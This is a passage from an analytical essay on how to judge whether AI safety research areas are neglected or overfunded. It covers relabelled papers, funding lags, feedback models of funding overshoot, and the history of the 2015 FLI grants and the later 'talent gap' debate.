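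The 20% figure is correct only if the renamed papers don't belong in the area. If they do, last year's count should have included the equivalent work, which raises it from 100 to 140 and lowers real growth to about 14%. Either definition is valid, provided that the same one is used in both years.

Renaming also makes the areas those 40 papers came from look smaller. If the papers previously counted as robustness research, robustness now seems to have lost 40 papers, and someone may call it neglected.

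Researchers can relabel their work honestly. A cryptographer may read the Alignment Project's agenda and realise that a proof she is already working on would help people supervise AI. Giving it a new title makes it easier for safety researchers to find. But if she then wins a grant, the money may pay for a proof she would have finished anyway.

Funders can make relabelling harder by specifying how a study must work. Open Philanthropy required unlearning methods to withstand an attacker with the model's weights, which would have forced many applicants to run a new experiment. If it had asked only for work on "robust unlearning", applicants could have complied by changing the title of their existing work.

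Text-matching software offers limited protection against relabeling, because an applicant who borrows a funder's vocabulary will look closer to the funder's topic even if the planned experiments are the same. Programs can also misclassify ordinary words. When Myers ran his own abstract through the library's indexing software, it assigned the heading "Elasticity" in the mechanical sense, as in a stretched spring.

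### Why a count can miss the money

Counts of papers also lag well behind funding. The Alignment Project opened its call in July 2025 and announced its awards in February 2026. A one-year project that started that spring would finish in spring 2027. A conference might publish the results later that year, and an annual survey might include them in December, 29 months after the call opened. A two-year project would take a year longer.

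Papers appear some time after the grants that fund them, so an area can have plenty of money and almost no papers. Anyone who relies on papers will still call it neglected, and grant lists would be a better guide during the lag. The lag can also make a grant look effective too soon, because papers published shortly after an award often report work that was nearly complete when the money arrived.

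Work inside companies may never appear in public counts. A company could expand its control team from five people to 50 and publish nothing about it. If a grant then lets three researchers leave that company and do the same work at a nonprofit, the public count rises by three even though no more people are working on the problem.

Changing the categories causes a different kind of error. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has separate headings for capability tests, autonomy tests, weapons tests, measures of progress towards human-level AI, and tests of situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The five headings list 69 papers in total, if no paper appears twice, but some list only five or six. If another edition combined them into one busy area, the new arrangement would look like a change in research.

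No standard list of categories exists. O'Brien and colleagues grouped situational awareness with deception, scheming and persuasion. Delaney and colleagues gave better use of human feedback its own category. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at the academic centre CHAI, instead puts training on human feedback under value learning, along with several other methods. The researcher says the list probably favours the areas they know best. Anyone comparing these sources would have to re-sort the papers into one set of categories.

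### When an area grows and its share shrinks

An area's share of funding can fall while its funding rises. If an area's budget grew from $10 million to $15 million while Coefficient Giving's total for technical safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million to $351 million, the area would have 50% more money, but its share would fall from 6.0% to 4.3%. It would need about $21 million to keep its original share.

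The area's supporters could truthfully say that its share of funding had dropped by more than a quarter, and a sceptic could correctly reply that it had more money than ever. If returns are logarithmic and the area's value hasn't changed, the next dollar does two-thirds as much good as before, which supports the sceptic.

But the supporters may still have the better argument about where the next dollar should go. If we treat everything else in the total as one area, its funding rose from $158 million to $336 million, so the next dollar there does only 47% as much good as it did before. The smaller area has therefore become about 40% more attractive relative to the rest, provided that neither area's value has changed. That may well be false, since other areas often grow because people have found better projects in them. A falling share is a reason to look at those projects, but it isn't enough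 to show that the smaller area now deserves more money.

A subject can also appear to be growing or shrinking depending on which grants someone cites. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026) tracks two decades of grants from NSERC, Canada's main funder of science and engineering. Physical chemistry and several related subjects gained in Partnership grants but lost in Discovery and training grants. The study suggests that these subjects may have become more relevant to industry.

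### More people, more papers

By several counts, AI safety grew quickly between 2022 and 2025. The staff figures below are in full-time equivalents and come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* and an earlier post by the same author.

| What someone counted | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | about 300 | about 600 | 2 times |
| Non-technical safety staff | about 100 | about 500 | 5 times |
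| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | 45 | over 300 | over 6 times |
| Safety papers accepted by leading AI conferences | about 600 | over 2,000 | over 3 times |

Non-technical work grew fastest, from a quarter of all staff to 45%. That fits poorly with Dickens's impression that research gets far more funding than policy or advocacy, but non-technical staff include governance researchers, and he was concerned with advocates.

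The Google Scholar figure is the most open to relabelling, because researchers choose their own tags. A law professor who has studied technology regulation for 20 years can become an AI governance researcher by editing a profile. The staff count is less open to relabelling, since it starts from organisations that work on AI safety. But it misses many university researchers, which may partly explain why the number of papers grew faster than the number of technical staff.

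Even counting staff takes a lot of judgement. In the comments on the 2022 post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, readers disagreed about Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One person counted 21 research fellows there but used five as a conservative estimate, because many worked mainly for other organisations. A reader pointed out that one of the five people on a relevant page was already in another institute's total, and that a second didn't seem to focus on safety. A few decisions like these can noticeably change an estimate of 300 or 400 people.

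The author also updated the model behind the later post. The update raised the estimates for earlier years, which lowered the estimated growth rate. Comparing the 2022 estimate with the 2025 one therefore mixes growth in the field with changes in the counting method.

The 2025 calls can't explain most of this growth. In the graphs in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, non-technical work speeds up around 2023, though a straight line also fits the whole period from 2010 to 2025 well. Both calls came later, and both were for technical research. Most conference papers accepted in 2025 were under way before Open Philanthropy or the UK institute had awarded any money through its call, because researchers submit papers months before they are accepted.

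These totals don't show which technical areas grew. The *Shallow Review* seems better suited to that question because it lists papers by topic and reached its third annual edition in 2025. To measure growth from it, someone would have to apply the same categories, search methods and inclusion standards to all three editions, and group papers by publication date rather than by the edition in which they first appeared.

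The review's staff estimates are too broad to show whether an area has grown. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 full-time equivalents work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. That range would still be correct if the area grew from four people to 16.

There is good evidence that the field as a whole was growing before the calls, but very little on whether the calls moved people between areas. These counts would not be enough to support, for example, a claim in 2026 that interpretability had grown at the expense of theory.

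### Comparing winners with near misses

The best way to measure additionality is to follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant and see whether their projects went ahead anyway. The Alignment Project already has a suitable group in the 41 applicants it shortlisted but did not fund.

Suppose a funder followed the 15 grant winners with the lowest scores and the 15 rejected applicants with the highest. Three years later, 12 of the winners and five of the rejected applicants have carried out their projects. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about five of the winners would have carried out their projects without the grant. The other seven of the 12 projects, or 58%, are additional.

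With groups this small, chance alone could change the answer a lot. The true figure in this example might be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. To narrow that range, several funders would need to pool their results, or one would need to repeat the exercise over several rounds.

Anyone who compares the Alignment Project's funded and rejected applicants should record where the rejected applicants later found money. If Coefficient Giving pays for a project that the Alignment Project turned down, the project goes ahead in both cases, and the Alignment Project's grant looks unnecessary, but only because another funder stepped in. If both funders made the same calculation, each could conclude that its own money achieved nothing. The rejected applicants had also spent weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, which may have made them more likely to go ahead than people who never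 applied.

Winners may still be better than losers, even near the cut-off. Myers avoided this problem by using differences between institutes' budgets, and the Alignment Project may offer similar differences in funding. Its Canadian partner paid for four Canadian projects, so a Canadian proposal may have had a better chance than an equally good one from elsewhere. OpenAI's late gift paid for more vetted projects than the original budget could have. A study could compare the projects that won only because of that money with the best of those that missed out.

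### Following authors

Even a good comparison of grant winners and losers can go wrong if it identifies alignment research by keyword, because winners have more reason to use the funder's words. It is safer to compare what each researcher did before and after the funding decision.

*Become a better you* (Yu, 2021) measured changes in research direction using the publication records of more than 14,000 physicists. Physicists who changed direction more also tended to gain more in scientific impact, but the size of the change was unrelated to how many papers they wrote. The link with impact is encouraging for a funder who wants researchers to change direction, but it is only a correlation. Scientists may change direction when they have found an unusually good idea, and a grant can't give everyone such an idea.

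For AI safety, a reviewer could compare each applicant's papers from the three years before a funding call with those from the three years after it, removing the titles so that fashionable terms have less influence. Comparing the methods, data and citations would show more clearly whether the research had changed. If an author's new "alignment" papers use the same experiments and cite the same literature as the old ones, the author has probably just renamed the work. Tracking authors would also show whether a subfield's new researchers came from elsewhere in AI safety or from outside it. A researcher who moves from interpretability to control leaves the field the same size, while an economist who joins from outside makes it larger.

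Papers usually name the grants that supported them, which gives funders another way to link their money to results. *Funding acknowledgement analysis* develops this method for nanotechnology and notes that tracing is harder when researchers have several grants and their collaborators have others. Authors can also thank a funder for a paper they would have written anyway, so acknowledgements are more useful for finding funded papers than for judging whether the money was needed.

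Publication records don't show what researchers work on after they join a company and stop publishing. A funder would have to ask them directly, and it should ask unsuccessful applicants too.

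## When does funding correct a shortage, and when does it overshoot?

A claim of neglect can become false because people believe it. Suppose a researcher reports that only five people work on a topic, and ten funders each respond by paying for two more. The field then has 25 people, but published counts may still show five for a couple of years, and anyone who relies on them will keep sending money.

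People who call an area neglected usually hope to attract enough funding that it no longer is. Whether that funding corrects the shortage or overshoots depends largely on how strongly funders react and how soon they learn what other funders have done.

### Can a forecast stay true once people react to it?

Economists have long worried about a similar problem with forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. If the forecaster publishes a new number that allows for people's reaction, people react to that one too, and the process seems to have no end.

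Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their argument with the equation p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is what happens, and R describes how people react. The forecast is correct when R(P) = P.

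For example, suppose an area will get 20 units of funding next year if nobody publishes anything. If someone does publish a forecast, funders add half the difference between 50 and the forecast:

R(P) = 20 + 0.5 × (50 − P)

A forecast of 20 leads funders to provide 35, and a forecast of 35 leads them to provide 27.5, so both forecasts are wrong. A forecast of 30 is correct because it leads them to provide 30.

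Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists whenever R is continuous and bounded. R is continuous if a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded if the outcome stays within fixed limits, such as 0 and 100. On a square graph of outcomes against forecasts, R is then an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

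A forecaster who publishes, sees the error and corrects it may never reach this value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called it a tempting mistake to read their theorem as describing such a process. If the funders in the example added 1.5 times the difference instead of half, corrected forecasts would go from 20 to 65, fall to zero, and then alternate between 95 and zero. A forecast of 38 would have been right from the start.

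To find a correct forecast, the forecaster has to know R, including how many people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone discovering it. Nobody knows how AI safety funders as a group would respond to a survey. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

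A claim of neglect often fails the continuity condition because it is a yes-or-no claim. Suppose funders fill the gap whenever a trusted expert calls an area neglected, and do nothing otherwise. The expert's claim will soon be false if she makes it, but would have stayed true if she had kept quiet. She can avoid this by including an amount. "This area deserves funding up to 50 units" can be as true when the area has 40 units as when it has 20.

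### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a machine-learning paper, studies what happens when someone keeps updating a prediction that affects its own outcome, which it calls a performative prediction. In its example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies commonly retrain a model when the data shift, but the new model then changes the data again.

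Perdomo and colleagues define a stable point as a model that is the best predictor of the data its own use produces. If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear when people act on that model, the stable model θ* satisfies:

θ* = the θ with the smallest expected error on D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on the data it has produced gives back the same model.

Some problems have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An expert has the same problem if every claim of neglect triggers a rush of funding that makes the claim false.

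Their main theorem shows when retraining does settle down. Under certain conditions on how errors are measured, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, and β and γ describe the shape of the error function. If the data react weakly enough to keep this factor below 1, retraining settles. At 0.5, for example, the distance at least halves every round. If the reaction is strong enough to raise the factor to 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

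Stability doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable points settle on the model with the greatest error once the model's own effects are counted. Perdomo later proved that an algorithm can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average despite influencing them, even if people's reactions change abruptly. But he also showed that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

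A research field could settle on a funding split in a similar way. If every funder believes that an area deserves half the budget, the area will get half. The spending data will match the plan, and nobody will learn whether a third would have been better.

Perdomo's method is also hard to apply to grantmaking because it relies on repeated trials. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many observations. A funder that runs one call for proposals a year would need a very long time to collect them.

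### A simple model with old data

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two equally valuable areas share 100 units of funding a year. Returns diminish in the same way in both, so the best split is 50–50. One area has 20 and has had 20 for years. Each year, funders close a fraction k of the gap they can see, but their data are d years old. If e(t) is the area's shortfall below 50 in year t, then:

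e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t−d)

A delay of two years is realistic, since the results of even a one-year grant can take longer than that to reach an annual survey. With d = 2, the area's funding develops as follows:

| Year | k = 0.1 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 23 | 29 | 35 | 41 |
| 2 | 26 | 38 | 50 | 62 |
| 3 | 29 | 47 | 65 | 83 |
| 4 | 31.7 | 53.3 | 72.5 | 89.3 |
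| 5 | 34.1 | 56.9 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 36.2 | 57.8 | 65 | 57.8 |
| 7 | 38.0 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 30.3 |
| 8 | 39.6 | 54.7 | 42.5 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 41.0 | 52.4 | 35 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 42.2 | 50.4 | 33.1 | 17.0 |

At k = 0.5 the area reaches the right level in year 2, and funders should stop there. But their data come from year 0, when the area had 20, so they add another 15. In year 3 they see the 35 from year 1 and add 7.5 more. They first see a balanced field in year 4, when the area has 72.5. If returns are logarithmic, the next unit would then do 2.6 times as much good in the other area. Funders later also take money away for too long, because the data still show a surplus after it has gone.

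In this model, funding rises and falls because funders react strongly to old data. An outsider could easily mistake this pattern for a fad, even though no funder copies another or follows a fashion.

With a two-year delay, the area never passes 50 if k is below about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.62 it overshoots, but the swings die away. Above 0.62 the swings grow, and at k = 0.7 the rule would give the area more than the entire budget by year 13.

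If the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor λ each year, putting e(t) = λ^t into the equation gives k = λ²(1 − λ). For λ between 0 and 1, k is then at most 4/27, or about 0.15, which is the lower limit. With a larger k, the shortfall can't shrink steadily and has to swing past zero. The upper limit is 2 sin 18°, or about 0.62.

Several funders can together overshoot even if each is cautious. If five funders each close a tenth of the gap, unaware of the others, the result is the k = 0.5 column. With seven funders, it is the k = 0.7 column. Each could check its plan against the model and correctly conclude that closing a tenth would be safe if no one else were acting.

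How much does overshoot matter? With logarithmic returns, the good done each year is ln(x) + ln(100 − x), where x is the area's funding. The loss in any year is the difference between this total and the total at 50–50. The next table adds up the losses over ten years and compares them with the loss from leaving the area at 20 throughout:

| k | Highest funding in ten years | Loss compared with doing nothing |
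|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.2 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 51.2 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 57.8 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 89.3 | 137% |

Funders who close half the visible gap each year overshoot badly, but they lose less than funders who close a tenth and never overshoot. Of these five values, 0.3 does best, although it takes the area well past 50. At 0.7, the swings do more harm than the original neglect. Some overshoot is therefore worth accepting, but the comparison leaves out the cost of hiring people and then letting them go, which would favour smaller steps.

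### Engineers and lawyers

The model is related to the cobweb model, which economists use for markets where producers must decide how much to supply long before they can sell it. When pork is expensive, farmers raise more pigs. The pigs reach the market at about the same time, so the price drops. Farmers then cut back, and pork becomes expensive again.

Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied this idea to people who need years of training. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) goes through the cycle step by step:

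1. Demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded its space agency, NASA, in 1958.
2. Nobody can train an engineer overnight, so wages rise and employers complain of a shortage.
3. The high wages attract more students to engineering.
4. About four years later the students graduate together, wages drop, and people talk of a glut.
5. Fewer students enrol, which leads to a smaller shortage another four years on.

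A bad forecast can make such a cycle worse. According to Palacio-Vera, the economist Rothschild added public forecasts to a cobweb market in 1964. The swings in price died away when the forecasts were perfect and the conditions were right, but with imperfect forecasts the price never reached equilibrium.

Engineering enrolment in the United States fell in the early 1970s and rose to a record in the early 1980s, with the number of first-year students peaking in 1982. *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) extended Freeman's model to 1986, and the model tracked these changes closely. Research spending and engineers' relative starting salaries were among the most important factors.

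But Syverson names two main sources of instability, the training delay and the government's changing demand for specialists, so the swings don't prove that students overreacted to old information. If a government expands a space programme and later cuts it, enrolment may rise and fall even though students responded sensibly to each change. An AI safety topic could boom and shrink in the same way if changes in models made the work more useful and then less useful. To distinguish this from overshoot, a reviewer would need to know whether the best level of funding had changed.

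Students can also look ahead. In Ryoo and Rosen's model, they consider how many engineers will be competing for jobs when they graduate, so fewer enrol if engineering schools are already full. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) reports that Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about expectations and concluded that students do look ahead. This makes supply less volatile than in the simple cobweb model. The published version of their paper, *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), says the model fits the data "reasonably well".

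Lawyers also train for years, but the economist Peter Pashigian found no cobweb in their market. In Syverson's account, the number of lawyers adjusted too slowly to swing back and forth. Law schools took time to add places, which had much the same effect as a small k. So a delay is not enough to cause overshoot if the response is gradual.

Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments shouldn't subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about future conditions than the people in the market do. Much of this advice doesn't apply to AI safety, where no market pays for most of the benefit and funders' plans account for much of the demand. A doctoral student can't look up what control researchers will earn in five years, but a large funder may have a good idea of how many it intends to support. If the funder doesn't share that information, even a forward-looking student has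 to guess at future demand.

### The bar that everyone wants to find empty

Funders face another problem when they all want to fund what the others don't. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) studies this using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In the paper's version, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go, knowing only how many came in earlier weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. A prediction that everyone shares turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

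Arthur simulated this on a computer. He gave each person a different set of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60, although the rules people used kept changing. Regular cycles disappeared quickly. If several people noticed that the bar filled up every third week, they stayed home that week and the pattern broke.

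This result is encouraging for a field with many independent funders, because their guesses can roughly balance without a central plan, as long as the guesses differ. Arthur notes that if every rule could only predict attendance below 60, all 100 people would go every time. Funders who all use the same outdated count of researchers could make that mistake, because each would keep concluding that there was room.

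AI safety also has far fewer funders than El Farol has customers, and a grant lasts longer than one visit to the bar. Attendance in Arthur's model varied from week to week around its average. If funding varies in the same way, a research area can have enough money on average over ten years and still lose its best people in a year when funding is short.

### Which assumptions make overshoot more likely?

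The simple model treats all funders as equally ignorant, which exaggerates the risk of overshooting in AI safety. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money and knows what it has granted without waiting for a survey, so part of the delay disappears for most of the money. The greater risk comes from several smaller or newer funders responding to the same claim.

Some people also look at calls for proposals rather than old data. Dickens did this when he set technical research aside, before most of the funded work could have shown up in paper counts.

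A growing budget makes overshoot easier to reverse. In a fixed budget of 100, reducing an area from 72.5 to 50 means ending projects. If the budget is growing, funders can hold the area at 72.5 and put new money elsewhere, and the area will be back to half the total once the budget reaches 145. Coefficient Giving's safety spending slightly more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. At that rate, reaching 145 would take about six months.

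Growth makes old data more misleading, though. Suppose an area received 50 of 100 units of funding two years ago and now receives 200 of 400. A funder who compares the old 50 with today's 400 will think the area gets an eighth of the money, when it still gets half. Using figures from the same year for the area and the total would avoid this error.

If a small field needs at least 30 units to produce anything, the cautious path in the first table produces nothing for three years, at 23, 26 and 29 units, while funders who close half the gap pass 30 in the first year. Rising returns therefore justify a large first step, but they also increase the risk of overshoot if several funders each take that step without knowing about the others.

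They can even reverse how a claim affects its own truth. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. It makes sense for a funder to be a hermit where returns are falling, but a tracker when a field is below its minimum size, because a contribution is then worthless unless others join in. An announcement that a tiny field is about to get enough money may then come true because funders believe it.

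Researchers' reluctance to change subjects makes wild swings in staff less likely but does little to prevent overspending. It slows the growth of an area, much as a shortage of places slowed growth in the number of lawyers. But if money arrives faster than people, some of it will go on higher pay or weaker projects. A funder who counts only researchers will still see a shortage and may add even more money. And because switching is hard, people who have done it may be slow to leave, so a surplus of researchers could last longer than a surplus of money.

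The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the best split. Suppose funders aim for 50 but the best level is 35. The path at k = 0.1 never overshoots its target, but it passes the best level in year 6 and keeps climbing. Because the growth looks smooth, funders couldn't detect the mistake from spending data. They could tell that the money now does less good in AI safety than elsewhere only from the quality of the weakest grants.

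### How funders can avoid overshoot

Taking smaller steps is the simplest remedy. In the funding model, closing a fifth of the visible gap each year instead of half lowers the peak from 72.5 to 51.2. Machine-learning researchers use a similar remedy called regularised retraining, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as a way to slow retraining and prevent large jumps between updates.

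Expanding in small steps delays good projects, and a field below its minimum size may achieve nothing in the meantime. A funder can limit these problems by making one grant large enough to get the field started and then expanding slowly. Small steps are most useful when the target is uncertain, because the funder can judge the early projects before committing more money.

Fresher data allow funders to move fast with less risk. At k = 0.5, the peak falls from 72.5 to 57.5 if the data are one year old instead of two. With current data, the area never passes 50. The limits for other delays are:

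| Age of data | No overshoot up to | Swings grow above |
|---|---|---|
| Current | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| 1 year | k = 0.25 | k = 1 |
| 2 years | k = 0.15 | k = 0.62 |
| 3 years | k = 0.11 | k = 0.45 |

Funders can get much of the improvement without faster surveys by subtracting the commitments made since the data were collected. In year 2 of the k = 0.5 example, the data show a shortfall of 30, but funders have since added 30, so the gap has closed. The students in Ryoo and Rosen's model similarly allow for everyone already enrolled.

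This works only if funders know about one another's grants. They could publish each grant when they approve it, with its amount, length and research area. Doing so takes staff time, and some recipients may want privacy. The figures would still miss most company research, and they would overstate current work when a grantee has money but can't find anyone to hire. A funder should therefore check now and then whether the promised projects have begun.

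When funders share their plans, they also learn about money that nobody has committed yet. Five funders who know about one another could each close 4% of the gap, for a combined k of 0.2, or let one of them take the lead. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and AISI's agenda both linked to other organisations in the field, but funders can't learn from a list of links how much others plan to spend on each topic.

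Shared plans can also lead everyone to hold back. If each funder hears that four others are interested in an area, all five may decide that it no longer needs them, just as customers in the El Farol bar problem stay home because they expect a crowd. Each funder therefore has to share amounts and dates, and tell the others if its plan falls through. More seriously, funders who agree on a single plan will also share its mistakes. They can reduce this risk by estimating an area's value separately before they compare budgets.

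The last remedy is to state the level of funding at which a claim of neglect expires. Someone might write, "This area needs up to 50 units a year, and I would want to reassess after that." Such a claim doesn't become false when the first funder acts on it, and later readers can tell when it no longer applies.

The level at which a claim of neglect expires has to be measured in committed money. In the k = 0.5 example, growth would stop in year 2 if the claim expired once commitments reached 50. If expiry depended on published spending instead, funders wouldn't learn that the claim had expired until year 4, when the area was already at its peak of 72.5. Setting a lower level wouldn't solve the problem, because the published figure is still 20 in year 2.

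O'Brien and colleagues' survey almost has an expiry level already, because its tractability question was about an additional $10 million. Once an area has received that much new money, a funder can no longer use its old score to judge what the next $10 million would do.

Choosing the level is hard because nobody knows the best allocation. An expert who wants money for her own field has a reason to set it high. If she sets it too low, funders may abandon a good area just as it becomes productive. The value of the work can also rise, as Berger thought it had by 2025, which would justify a higher level. So when funding reaches the level, funders should review the area before adding more, and keep paying for the projects they have already promised to support.

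## What happened after earlier claims of neglect or shortage?

Most projects funded through the 2025 calls are still running, so nobody can yet trace either call from the original claim to the funding and then to later claims. Four older claims have had time to produce results that outsiders can examine: one about AI safety in 2015, one about the supply of people for charitable work, and two about medical research.

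### The first grants for AI safety

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, ran what it called the first grant programme of its kind. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, described AI safety as a new branch of research that had "begun to take off". This description makes the field sound young and promising but gives no figure for the field's size, so later readers can't use it as a baseline for measuring growth.

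The money came mainly from Elon Musk, who funded a $10 million programme. The call was the programme's first wave, in which FLI planned to give out about $6 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Tegmark (2015) reported in *And the winners are…* that almost 300 proposals arrived. FLI chose 37 teams, about one in eight, and planned to pay them about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, roughly a sixth of that total.

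The sums were small by the standards of 2025. Many of the projects received funding for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

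Two years later, the second funder, Open Philanthropy, published its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" when they decided to contribute. Some of the eight might have received money anyway if FLI had cut other teams' budgets.

Open Philanthropy also influenced which proposals won. Dario Amodei, one of its scientific advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and ten did. Staff believed, but weren't certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Four of them won grants. If those four were not among the eight marginal projects, up to 12 of the 37 projects, about a third, may have depended on Open Philanthropy, which supplied a sixth of the money.

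Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the call and later joined Open Philanthropy, judged how good the projects were and whether they needed the grant. He had little confidence in some of these judgements, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

| Projects | Number | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
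| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely, for at least some |
| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done something similar |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No judgement given |

If no project appears twice, the table covers 29 of the 37. Dewey thought nine were both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise, while up to 14 might have gone ahead in some form without the call. These are rough guesses by someone who had helped to run the programme, but he did at least try to estimate what it added.

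Staff also came away more worried about relabelling, in proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety".

Open Philanthropy did not count how many recipients stayed in the field. In 2017 it was too early to do so, since most projects still had about half their time left. It did pass on FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that recipients had organised or attended, but these don't measure retention, since a person who attended a workshop in 2016 may have left the field by 2018.

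There were only 37 teams, so someone could still do the count by checking whether each leader kept publishing on safety after the grant ended. Their work before the grant would matter just as much. Grace was already running AI Impacts when she won her grant, so her staying in the field would be little evidence that the programme brought new people in.

The available evidence suggests that the programme was more a correction for neglect than an excess of funding. If a funder has given too much, its weakest grants should be poor. Open Philanthropy read the first-year reports of the eight marginal projects and thought six had gone fairly well. Howie Lempel, who led its involvement, thought the benefits were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time.

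The programme may also have influenced government funding, but that link is weaker. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, partly because of an open letter FLI had published. Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's funding calls. Open Philanthropy did not know whether FLI's grant programme had played any part in the official's decision to contact him.

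### A shortage of talent

The grants soon became evidence for a different claim, that AI safety was short of researchers more than money. In November 2015, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* argued that effective altruists focused too much on raising money and too little on finding people. One of its examples was AI safety, where Musk had given $10 million and Open Philanthropy had added only about $1 million because it thought the remaining high-quality proposals needed no more. Other rich donors wanted to fund safety research but thought there were too few capable researchers.

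Within a few months of FLI's awards, the field's reported problem had changed from a lack of money to a lack of people. The funding changed the claims quickly, and without a survey.

80,000 Hours defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. For example, if a researcher would cost $100,000 a year and a laboratory would rather have the researcher than an extra $500,000, the laboratory is short of that kind of researcher. The organisation suggested asking leaders how they would make this trade. When it asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding an especially good researcher was worth to them, the lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions.

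Benjamin Todd, who wrote the article, also expected the shortage to grow over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people who had taken well-paid jobs to donate would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, and he expected Open Philanthropy to go from giving tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. Nothing comparable was about to increase the number of people doing the work, so he advised fewer people to earn money for donation and more to work directly on the problems.

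Surveys of leaders seemed to support him. Organisations in the community said they placed a high financial value on their most recent hire. But 80,000 Hours asked in the title of a follow-up what such answers meant, if anything, and why the organisations weren't hiring faster.

Meanwhile, many people had taken the advice and applied for jobs. In early 2019, Open Philanthropy reported that more than 800 people had applied for its research analyst positions in 2018 and that it had hired five. At about the same time, an anonymous applicant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had applied for about 20 jobs over a year without getting an offer.

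A hire can be worth a great deal while one more applicant is worth almost nothing, so a surplus of applicants three years after a reported shortage is not necessarily overshoot. With five posts and 800 applicants, a new applicant who is no better or worse than the others on average has about a 0.6% chance of ranking in the top five. Even if she does, the employer gains only the difference between her and the person she displaces. The leaders were asked about people they had already found, tested and trained, but readers seem to have taken the answer as a guide to how badly those leaders needed applications.

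80,000 Hours came to much the same view. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, which the EA Forum Wiki (2022) dates to November 2018, its staff wrote that confusion about the term had been growing and that this was "partly our fault". They explained that problem areas lack people with specific skills and rarely lack talent in general. The following April, they added a notice to the 2015 article warning that it could mislead anyone who did not also read the clarification. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020) later advised naming the kinds of people each problem needed.

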